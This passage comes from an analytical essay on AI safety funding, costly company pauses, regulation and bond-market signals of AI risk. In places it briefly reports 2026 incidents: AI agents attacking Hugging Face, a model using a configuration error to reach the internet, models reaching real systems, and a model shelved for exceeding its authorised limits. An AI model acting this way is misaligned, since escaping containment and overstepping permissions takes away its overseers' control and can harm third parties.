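| US CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | $10–11 million | The whole centre | ARI; Gates and Szakal |
| EU AI Office | 2026 | Over 40 staff | The AI safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | Over $1 billion | New AI safety commitments, some lasting several years | Coefficient Giving |
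| Longview Philanthropy | 2026 | $350 million | Donations that it directs, an estimate | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2026 | $250 million | Grants for "AI resilience", an estimate | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| AI companies | 2026 | Unknown | Their own safety work | None |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | 2026 | $725 billion | All planned capital spending | Tom's Hardware |
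| 1% of US GDP | 2026 | $310 billion | Jones's lower benchmark | Calculation |

For every dollar of published safety money, the four firms plan to invest about $380. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because data centres are expensive and safety research mostly pays for people. It could also change considerably with company spending on safety. If AI companies spent the equivalent of 1% of the four firms' planned $725 billion on safety, that would be about $7 billion, nearly four times what governments and donors provide. But it is very unlikely that companies spend enough to bring the total to 1% of US GDP, since that would take about $308 billion, more than 40% of the four firms' total planned investment.

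Shulman and Thornley set a lower benchmark. Their proposed package of US government spending includes at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance over a decade, or $1 billion a year. Donors alone give more than that in 2026, but CAISI's annual budget is about a hundredth of it.

### Problems with the totals

It is often unclear which spending counts as safety spending. To make a chatbot useful, companies ask people to compare its answers and then train it to give the kind they prefer. This training makes the chatbot less likely to help with a crime, but it also makes it a product that people will pay for, so a company could reasonably count all of the cost as safety spending, or none. Government spending is ambiguous in the same way. Gates and Szakal list cyber, chemical and biological threats among the things CAISI would study with its extra $17 million, but they also say the money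 would advance America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors".

Estimates of the total vary widely, both for this reason and because much giving is private. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, put worldwide spending in 2024 at "just over $100m" and concluded that the United States should spend thousands of times more. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.) Yet Coefficient alone committed $168 million in 2024. The *AI safety funder bulletin* credits Coefficient with $400 million in 2025, while Coefficient reports $351 million.

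Coefficient's 2026 figure also counts commitments that will be spent partly in later years. It includes more than $70 million that Redwood Research, a laboratory studying how to control untrustworthy AI, will use over two years, and may include a $68 million grant that the research group Epoch AI will use over three. Some of the increase also pays for higher costs. Coefficient encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and for salaries high enough to compete for the best people, so the amount of research will grow by less than the threefold increase in funding.

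An agency's budget is a poor measure of its influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. (At current exchange rates, AISI has closer to eight times the funding.) But the article's main criticism is that the US government has sidelined CAISI. The White House removed CAISI's newly chosen leader after four days, and the administration later stopped the agency from publishing its assessments of models. Even with $100 million a year to test models, CAISI could still lack the power to make companies act on the results.

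Even an exact total would not show whether additional money would be well spent. A field with almost no money may have excellent projects waiting for funding, or too few people able to do the work. Coefficient says it finds many grants worth making but is limited mainly by a shortage of its own staff. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI struggles to recruit experts who could earn far more in industry. A bigger budget would help with salaries but would not produce new specialists within a year.

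The same money could also go to other causes. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post pointed out that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, while Jones's calculation values one at $10 million. A project can therefore pass the US government's cost-benefit test and still save far fewer lives per dollar than malaria nets. This objection matters more to a donor who values all lives equally than to a government that wants to protect its own citizens, few of whom would benefit from the nets.

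### Whether spending follows risk

If institutions spent in proportion to risk, the most dangerous threats would have the largest budgets. Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* is useful for testing this because he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from each threat in the same way. Besides his estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, he put the chance at 0.1% for nuclear war and one in a million for asteroids and comets.

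NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requested $304.2 million for the agency's planetary defence programme, which finds dangerous asteroids and studies how to deflect them. Congress gave about $3.1 billion in fiscal 2023 to four federal programmes that prepare for pandemics by developing and stockpiling vaccines and other medical supplies. The US Department of Energy received about $2.6 billion in fiscal 2024 to secure dangerous nuclear material and stop the spread of nuclear weapons. When Ord wrote, the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, had a yearly budget of $1.4 million including its small support unit, an amount he noted was less than an average McDonald's restaurant costs to run.

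| Danger | Ord's estimate for this century | Yearly spending | What is counted | Source for spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | $1.9 billion (2026) | Donors and the UK and US institutes | Sum of published figures |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | $3.1 billion (fiscal 2023) | Four US programmes, which also cover natural diseases | US appropriations |
| The same | The same | $1.4 million (about 2020) | Biological Weapons Convention | Ord |
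| Nuclear war | 0.1% | $2.6 billion (fiscal 2024) | US non-proliferation work | US appropriations |
| Asteroids and comets | 0.0001% | $304 million (fiscal 2026) | NASA's request | NASA |

By Ord's estimates, AI is 100,000 times as dangerous as asteroids, but work on reducing AI risk receives only about six times as much money as asteroid defence. Asteroid defence therefore gets about 16,000 times as much per unit of risk. Someone who trusts LeCun more than Ord should still find a disparity, because even if the risk from AI were 0.01% over the century, asteroid defence would get about 16 times as much per unit of risk.

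But much of the money for other risks goes on smaller disasters. NASA is looking for asteroids at least 140 metres across, which could devastate a region but would not end civilisation. Comparing expected deaths instead of existential risk takes these smaller disasters into account. In 2010 the US National Research Council estimated that asteroids kill an average of about 91 people a year, nearly all of them in rare, very large impacts. For AI, even the 0.08% probability that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave for 2030 under slow progress implies at least 660,000 expected deaths by then, compared with a few hundred from asteroids.

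So spending doesn't closely follow estimated risk. This doesn't prove that anyone is irrational, since a telescope removes a known part of the asteroid risk, while the effect of AI safety work is unknown. The totals also depend heavily on what counts as prevention. In a single year, the United States spent about $19 billion on its nuclear warheads and $2.6 billion on non-proliferation. Supporters of deterrence would count the warheads as prevention too, while opponents would call them the cause of the danger.

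### How asteroid defence got its money

Asteroid defence received very little money for a long time. Dreier (2023), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew by More Than 4000%*, describes how close calls led to studies and laws. A large asteroid passed near the Earth in 1989, a comet broke up and hit Jupiter in 1994, and in 2004 astronomers discovered that the asteroid Apophis would come very close. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020.

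It didn't pay for the search. For the next five years NASA spent less than $4 million a year on it, less than the travel budget of its headquarters, according to The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*. NASA missed the deadline. Spending then grew about 42-fold over 15 years, from $3.3 million to $137.8 million, according to the abstract of Dreier's paper. The growth began in 2010, when the White House asked for five times as much money for the search and President Obama set NASA the goal of sending astronauts to an asteroid. That goal meant NASA needed to know where the asteroids were. The danger had not changed since 2005, but the search had become useful to NASA's main business, which Dreier's subtitle calls "strategic alignment".

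The programme has since survived proposals to cut almost all the NASA science around it. For fiscal 2026 the White House proposed cutting NASA's planetary science from $2,764 million to $1,891 million, but raising planetary defence from $297 million to $304 million. Most of that was for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat. The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* reports that Congress gave the telescope $300 million, more than the $266 million requested. For fiscal 2027 the White House proposed cutting NASA's science by 46% (Dreier 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*). A congressional committee nevertheless gave NEO Surveyor $283.7 million to keep its launch on schedule, the American Geophysical Union reported (AGU 2026).

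Several features make asteroid defence easy to fund. Congress has set a numerical target, so NASA can report its progress. One agency is responsible, and the largest budget item is a spacecraft with a launch date and contractors who want it finished. Nobody makes money from asteroids, so no industry opposes the effort. Popular Science's *It’s not sci-fi* also reports that Americans support the spending.

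AI safety lacks most of these advantages. Nobody has defined what it would mean to find 90% of the danger from AI, and the people best placed to reduce that danger work for companies that profit from building AI. A government could still copy the asteroid programme by setting narrower targets, such as testing every new frontier model for its ability to help make a biological weapon. It could measure progress towards those targets even if it had no way to measure progress in reducing the risk of extinction.

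Funding for asteroid defence has been stable partly because of the NEO Surveyor telescope. Without it, NASA's 2026 request comes to only about $38 million. NASA plans for the total to drop to $81 million in fiscal 2028, when spending on the telescope falls away. Congress has shown that it will finish a project it has begun, but it may be less generous once the telescope is in space.

### Why prevention loses votes

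In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested whether American voters reward presidents for preventing disasters. They combined US county results from the presidential elections of 1988 to 2004 with records of natural disasters and federal disaster spending in each county. They separated relief, which the government pays after a disaster, from preparedness spending, such as money to strengthen buildings beforehand. They compared each county with itself over time to see whether the president's party did better when the county received more money, after accounting for disaster damage.

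Relief spending won votes, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on them. Healy and Malhotra also compared preparedness spending with later damage and estimated that each dollar prevented about $15 of future losses. The government nevertheless spent about $3 billion a year on relief in this period and only about $200 million on preparedness.

The estimates may be off because the money wasn't assigned to counties at random, and counties that seek preparedness grants may differ in other ways from those that don't. The sums may also have been too small for voters to notice. The return of $15 per dollar is higher than others have found. In 2019 the National Institute of Building Sciences estimated that federal mitigation grants saved an average of $6 per dollar. At either figure, prevention saved far more than it cost, but presidents had little electoral reason to fund it.

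This makes small budgets weaker evidence that governments don't believe in the risk. A president could be convinced that AI might kill millions of people and still expect to lose votes by taxing the public to prevent it. If the policy worked, there would be no disaster, and voters would see only the cost. The political incentive to prevent extinction is weaker still, because no one would survive to blame the government for neglecting the danger. Smaller AI accidents leave victims who expect help, and a unit that responds to rogue agents is easier to explain to voters than research into preventing them.

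Voters might reasonably ignore preparedness if they have no way to judge it. They can see a relief cheque, but would need figures like Healy and Malhotra's to know whether a flood barrier was worth the money. No such figures exist for AI, so even attentive voters could not tell a good safety programme from a useless one.

### Pandemic money after the outbreaks

Pandemics kill enough people to attract attention, but the attention fades. A group convened by the World Bank called its 2017 report *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*. In the United States, the anthrax letters of 2001 led Congress to pay states and cities to prepare for health emergencies. According to the non-profit Trust for America's Health, this funding fell from about $940 million a year in the early 2000s to $675 million in 2020, before adjusting for inflation. When Ebola spread in West Africa in 2014,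 Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency money. Zika reached the Americas a little over a year later. President Obama asked for $1.9 billion in February 2016, but Congress did not approve money until the end of September, when it agreed to $1.1 billion. In the meantime, his administration used money meant for Ebola.

The pattern continued after Covid-19, a far greater shock. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $81.7 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress did not provide it. In June 2023, as part of a deal on the national debt, Congress took back about $27 billion of unspent Covid money. In 2025 the US health department moved to cancel about $11.4 billion in grants from the Covid period. It also ended 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Companies had used the same technology to produce Covid vaccines within a year.

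Other countries were not much more consistent. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad to prepare for pandemics. The Pandemic Fund, which governments set up that year to help fill the gap, raised about $2 billion in its first round.

Some of this decline reflects lower need rather than neglect. A country needs fewer tests and emergency hospital beds when a pandemic ends, and some of the cancelled grants paid for such things. Congress's refusal of Biden's request is harder to defend. The request would have cost about $16 billion a year, a thousandth of the estimated cost of Covid-19 to the United States, so it would have paid for itself if it lowered the chance of another such pandemic by 0.1 percentage points a year. Congress may have doubted that the money would reduce the risk that much, but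 it had just seen what a pandemic costs, so ignorance of the danger can't explain the decision.

Private funding, by contrast, has grown. Coefficient's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. Its donors don't need votes, so it can give when the public has lost interest. But its grants are too small to replace a government programme, at less than a hundredth of what Biden wanted to spend each year.

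Government funding for AI safety may be entering the same cycle as pandemic funding. Obernolte argued for a larger CAISI the same week OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face, and Britain announced its extra £120 million after a series of such incidents. Before that, CAISI's funding had stayed at $10 million for three years despite repeated warnings from researchers. If the incidents stop, whether because of safeguards or luck, the pandemic record suggests that governments will be tempted to cut the money again. Multi-year grants give some protection against this, but most of them currently depend on one couple's fortune.

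## Decisions that cost companies and governments something

AI companies don't publish what they spend on safety, but they sometimes stop a training run or hold back a product, even though they can lose sales or part of their lead over rivals by doing so. These decisions are better evidence of what a company believes than its public statements, because an executive who privately dismisses the danger can call for caution as easily as one who fears it.

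The economist Michael Spence explained the logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). A degree can tell an employer that a worker is able, even if the worker learned nothing useful, provided that studying is so much harder for less able people that they wouldn't bother. A delay is informative in a similar way if a company that didn't care about the danger would not find it worthwhile. A company delays when

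*value it places on the extra safety + other gains from delaying > cost of the delay*

An observer who sees the delay can therefore infer that

*value it places on the extra safety > cost of the delay − other gains*

If a company accepts a delay that costs it $1 billion in sales and spares it an expected $300 million in lawsuits, it must value the extra safety at more than $700 million. If the delay spared it $1 billion in lawsuits, the decision would not be evidence that it values safety, since a company with no interest in safety might do the same. Even a company that values safety highly may be worried about harms smaller than extinction.

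Outsiders rarely know these sums, but they can ask some rougher questions:

- What did the company give up? Shelving a finished product usually costs more than postponing a plan.
- How long did the sacrifice last, compared with the company's lead over its rivals?
- Did a law, a court or a technical failure force the decision?
- Would a cheaper motive, such as avoiding bad publicity, have been enough?

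### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI first paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to the same source. It still began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, AFP reported, so the pause probably cost it few sales.

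On 20 September another model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted systems and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced the restart three weeks after it happened, on 23 October.

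In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the September pause had "a real competitive cost". If OpenAI were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the 11-day pause would use up about an eighth of its lead. That is a real sacrifice, but any software company might shut down a system after a breach until it had found the security flaw. OpenAI would also have faced more public anger, and possibly lawsuits, if its agents had escaped again. No law is known to have forced it to stop, but it had strong reasons to pause even if it never considered the risk of extinction.

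Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost OpenAI more. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October because it did not reliably keep within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a faulty product, and customers would have blamed OpenAI for the damage. The loss may also have been temporary, since the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was already waiting for version 6.2 when he wrote *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

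### Anthropic's dropped pledge and its delays

Anthropic's self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

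A company that promises to pause gives up nothing until it has to keep the promise. Anthropic's removal of its promise suggests that it thought it might have to pause, and that it cared more about keeping up with rivals than about pausing alone. But the removal doesn't show that the original promise was insincere. A company that never meant to keep its promise could have left it in place and quietly broken it, avoiding the embarrassment of removing it.

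Anthropic remained at least as cautious in practice when it dropped the pledge. That month it began holding back Mythos, a model especially skilled at hacking, and it continued until June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote on X that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei was defending his company, but four months is a long time to hold back a model when rivals are close behind.

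Anthropic also suspended certain tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments after an error in a security test let some of its models reach real computer systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic put the training pause at several weeks in a post on 31 August. Like OpenAI's pauses, the pause followed a failure that the company had to fix anyway.

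In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. The delay followed no known incident. Anthropic delayed the work because it had decided to require better security and alignment before training the next generation, according to a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

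Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a six-week delay equals half of a three-month lead. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*. Together they are perhaps 3% of its 5,300 employees, but they include some senior technical leaders, whose time is probably worth far more to the company than that percentage suggests. However, Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects during the delay, and *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) says these will recover part of the lost time.

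Anthropic has given two slightly different reasons for the delay. When it registered to sell shares in October, it told investors it was protecting its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and intellectual property from theft. In November Amodei gave alignment equal prominence. Both reasons can be true, since thieves could misuse a stolen model. But any company would protect its most valuable property, so if theft was the main reason, the delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic fears catastrophe.

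Outsiders also can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. If so, Anthropic gave up little by delaying. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The disclosure to investors also makes an outright invention somewhat less likely, because a company can get into legal trouble for lying in a prospectus.

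*Same Song, New Ticker* also cites a rise of about 7% in Anthropic's shares on the morning of the essay as a sign that the market did not see the delay as a cost. But investors had known about the delay for five weeks, and index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what the delay cost.

### Calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of Anthropic, Jared Kaplan. They did not promise to slow down themselves. Signing was probably safe for other employees because such senior people had signed. The statement is still evidence that concern is widespread in the companies, since many signatories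 presumably own shares that could lose value if development slowed.

Amodei went further on 12 September, in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work among their staff, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in regardless of what its rivals did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development "even at a cost".

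Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Meta may have acted as cautiously as some of the companies that endorsed the call.

Development did not obviously slow down after the call. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days later and two more on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. In November the non-profit METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's internal data, concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A company that works twice as fast as before but stops for six weeks of the year still gets almost 1.8 times as much done. A six-week delay is therefore small compared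 with Anthropic's acceleration, though substantial compared with its lead over rivals.

The promise about evaluators has led to more action. Amodei says evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the arrangement good but thinks the companies give evaluators less access than employees have, to protect their intellectual property.

At the end of November both companies proposed stronger measures for the whole industry. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and complained that OpenAI was making costly safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards. OpenAI also took a small step itself by publishing figures, which it regards as commercially sensitive, on how well its models predict text.

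Amodei said Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to develop more capable ones. He wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading company. The 14-day wait would delay valuable work, since in Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 gives some idea of how much delay Anthropic is willing to accept on its own, but a company that only wanted to slow its rivals would ask for the same law.

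### Why the companies paused

The table shows how the questions above apply to the main decisions. The last column lists motives that could explain each decision even without fear of a global catastrophe.

| Decision, all in 2026 | What the company gave up | Length | What came before it | Cheaper motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August pause | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks | Break-in at Hugging Face | Repairing its security |
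| OpenAI, September pause | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A model reached the internet | Repairing its security |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned release | Indefinite when reported | Poor results in internal tests | Avoiding blame for a faulty product |
| Anthropic, Mythos | General release | About four months | Evidence of strong hacking skills | Avoiding blame for attacks |
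| Anthropic, training environments | Some reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Models reached real systems | Repairing its security |
| Anthropic, next model | The start of pretraining | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic | Protecting trade secrets |

Three of the six decisions were pauses that followed security incidents, and those incidents are the simplest explanation for them. At least one company, OpenAI, started again after repairs. The companies may also have been worried about catastrophe, since someone who expects AI to escape human control would naturally treat a small escape as a warning. But a company that cared only about its own security would have behaved in much the same way.

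Concerns about liability and reputation probably influence all of these decisions. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) reports that Anthropic warned in its share filing that a serious accident involving any company's AI could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". A company therefore has a commercial reason to prevent disasters, though this reason is weakest for extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

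The same filing warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weaker evidence of belief than it looks, because companies that sell shares have to disclose risks and may be sued by investors if they leave one out. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes an expert on share offerings who says long lists of risks are common.

Anthropic's prospectus is evidence against the more cynical view that talk of danger is a way to advertise a powerful product. Axios reported that many people took a warning from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger that AI could kill everyone as deliberate "fear marketing" before the share sale. If fear sold shares, the prospectus would have been the obvious place to use it, but Mowshowitz found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for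 safety.

Competition mostly explains why the pauses were short. It may also help explain their timing, since a company loses less by delaying while its rivals are delayed too. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post observed that OpenAI had lost about as much time to safety problems in the autumn as Anthropic was giving up. That may be part of why Anthropic was able to accept losing six weeks.

Anthropic is less able than most companies to blame its shareholders. According to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, so it must by law weigh investors' profits against its stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. A company owned by its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. If Anthropic's leaders wanted a much longer delay, investors would struggle to stop them, although they could sell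 their shares or refuse to provide more money.

Holding back Mythos and delaying pretraining are the best evidence that a company acts on dangers before they occur, but both are modest steps compared with Amodei's own estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He can therefore believe his own estimate and still choose a short delay. The companies' conduct fits a real but limited concern about catastrophe, but incidents and competition explain more of the timing and length of the pauses than that concern does.

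### Binding laws and a voluntary accord

Governments can also lose tax revenue by passing laws that slow an industry, and a law is harder to abandon than a promise.

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including the loss of human control, and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, whose revenue in the year to September 2026 was about $35 billion, 3% would be about $1 billion. The Act became law in 2024, so it can't have been a response to the incidents of 2026.

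Most of the leading AI companies are American, however, so Europe risks less of its own industry by regulating them. Much of the Act also concerns ordinary harms such as discrimination. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk uses of AI, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, according to the *National Law Review*. The delay suggests that European governments became less willing to bear the cost of regulation, though it mainly affects the parts of the Act least concerned with catastrophe.

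American states have also imposed binding duties. An Illinois law requires audits of AI developers, which probably costs the state little because the largest developers are based elsewhere. California has more to lose because several of them are based there. Its 2025 law requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A company can also satisfy such a law without changing much. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with the California law and kept a separate policy.

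The federal government has preferred voluntary measures. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before general release, which could have delayed valuable products. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but no court can enforce it.

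The accord required almost no sacrifice from the government. Trump imposed no deadline or penalty and vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. The companies also gave up little, because they can ignore the accord without breaking the law, though doing so publicly would embarrass them. Compared with the EU's law, the accord is weak evidence that its signatories give catastrophic risk a high priority.

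The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. It will cost very little but could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that states were still making most of the rules at the end of November, although calls for new federal restrictions were growing. Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block the training of a model if they judged the risk unacceptable. Passing it would be much stronger evidence of concern than the accord, because the government would risk part of a lead over China that it badly wants to keep.

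## What bond prices say about expectations of AI

While company decisions show what a few executives were willing to give up, bond prices combine the choices of a very large number of savers and investors and depend on what they expect decades from now. A government bond is a promise to pay fixed sums on fixed dates, up to thirty years ahead in the United States. Someone who expects to be dead by then, or so rich that the money hardly matters, has little reason to buy one. If many people with savings expected either outcome because of AI, governments would have to pay more interest to borrow.

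Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed using long-term real interest rates to forecast transformative AI. They prefer interest rates to share prices because extinction would make shares worthless, while rapid growth might make them more valuable, so share prices could barely move even if investors strongly expected both. Expecting either extinction or rapid growth should raise real interest rates.

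### Why growth and extinction both raise real rates

Suppose a saver is deciding whether to lend one more dollar for a year at a real interest rate *r*. Lending costs her the satisfaction that the dollar would have bought today. Next year she gets back 1 + *r* dollars, but only if she is alive, and each dollar does less for her if she has become richer. She lends until the cost and the benefit are equal:

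*u′(c₀) = (1 + r) × β × (1 − δ) × u′(c₁)*

In the notation of Jones's model, *c₀* and *c₁* are this year's and next year's consumption, and δ is the risk of extinction over one year. If extinction becomes more likely, or if she expects to consume much more next year, the right side shrinks, and she will keep lending as much only if *r* rises. When everyone wants to lend less, borrowers compete for a smaller supply of savings and the market rate rises.

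For small yearly changes the equation simplifies to

*r = time preference + extinction hazard + (curvature of utility × growth)*

- Time preference is the part of the discount rate that comes from pure impatience. Chow and colleagues use 1% a year.
- The extinction hazard is the yearly risk δ. A parent who expects only her own death may still save for her children, but extinction leaves no heirs.
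- The curvature of utility measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a curvature of 1, someone who consumes 1% more gets 1% less satisfaction from an extra dollar, and at a curvature of 2 she gets 2% less. This is the same number as the risk aversion in Growiec and Prettner's table.
- Growth is the yearly increase in consumption per person.

With a curvature of 1 and growth of 1%, the formula gives a real rate of 2%, close to what rich countries pay. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well as AI that raises economic growth above 30% a year. At 30% growth, the formula gives a real rate of 31%, far above any in modern experience.

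Even a distant boom can affect today's prices, because the yield on a long bond (the yearly return to someone who buys it now and holds it until it matures) reflects the average of expected interest rates over the bond's remaining life. If investors were sure that growth would jump to 30% in twenty years, a thirty-year bond should already yield roughly 11% after inflation.

### How much a given risk of extinction would add

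A bond that pays $100 in ten years and yields 3% a year sells for about $74. If buyers come to believe there is a 50% chance that nobody will be left to collect the money, they will pay only half as much, or $37. Someone who buys at $37 and does collect earns about 10.4% a year. A 50% risk over ten years therefore adds about 7 percentage points to the yield. A 10% risk over twenty years, or about 0.5% a year, adds only about half a point.

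The table gives more cases. The last column assumes the danger ends when the period does, except in the first row, where the danger lasts longer than the bond.

| Belief about extinction | Hazard per year, and extra yield on a bond due when the period ends | Extra yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 25% before 2100 | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 10% within 20 years | 0.5 points | 0.35 points |
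| 10% within 10 years | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| 50% within 10 years | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% within 10 years | 23 points | 7.7 points |

An AI effect of half a percentage point would be almost impossible to pick out. _What Next for r*?_ (Rachel, 2025) estimates that changes in the supply of and demand for capital lowered the natural rate of interest in advanced economies by about 5 percentage points over half a century. The natural rate is the real rate that balances supply and demand for capital when monetary policy is neither stimulating nor restraining the economy. An economist would have to explain nearly all of that decline before attributing the last half-point to AI.

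Interest rates can therefore provide evidence against a widespread belief in near-certain doom, but little evidence against a widespread belief that the risk is 10%. They also provide little evidence against a widespread belief in a small chance of explosive growth. After ten years of 30% growth, an extra dollar would be worth about a twelfth as much as it would be without the boom, so expecting a boom discourages saving almost as much as expecting extinction does. A 10% chance that such a boom begins in twenty years adds only about 0.3 percentage points to the yield on a thirty-year bond.

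### Real rates and growth in practice

Evidence for the growth part of the formula used to be weak. Economists usually estimated real rates by subtracting past inflation from ordinary interest rates, but savers care about future inflation. Many also studied short-term rates, which central banks raise to slow the economy, so high rates often came before low growth. Chow and colleagues avoided the inflation problem by using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher long-term real rates preceded faster growth over the next ten to twenty years.

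They also collected professional forecasts of growth and inflation from 89 countries, and adjusted interest rates for the risk of government default. Real rates were higher where forecasters expected more growth, and tended to rise when forecasters became more optimistic. According to Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi's summary, the paper's June 2026 version again finds that medium-term real rates rise with both expected and actual growth.

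These results make the mechanism credible for ordinary growth, but the long forecasting periods overlap, so there are fewer independent observations than there appear to be in the charts. Growth expectations in the data also differ by at most a few percentage points, which makes it hard to predict what investors would do if they expected 30% growth. The results cannot be used to test the extinction term, and the closest evidence for it comes from how households save when they fear war.

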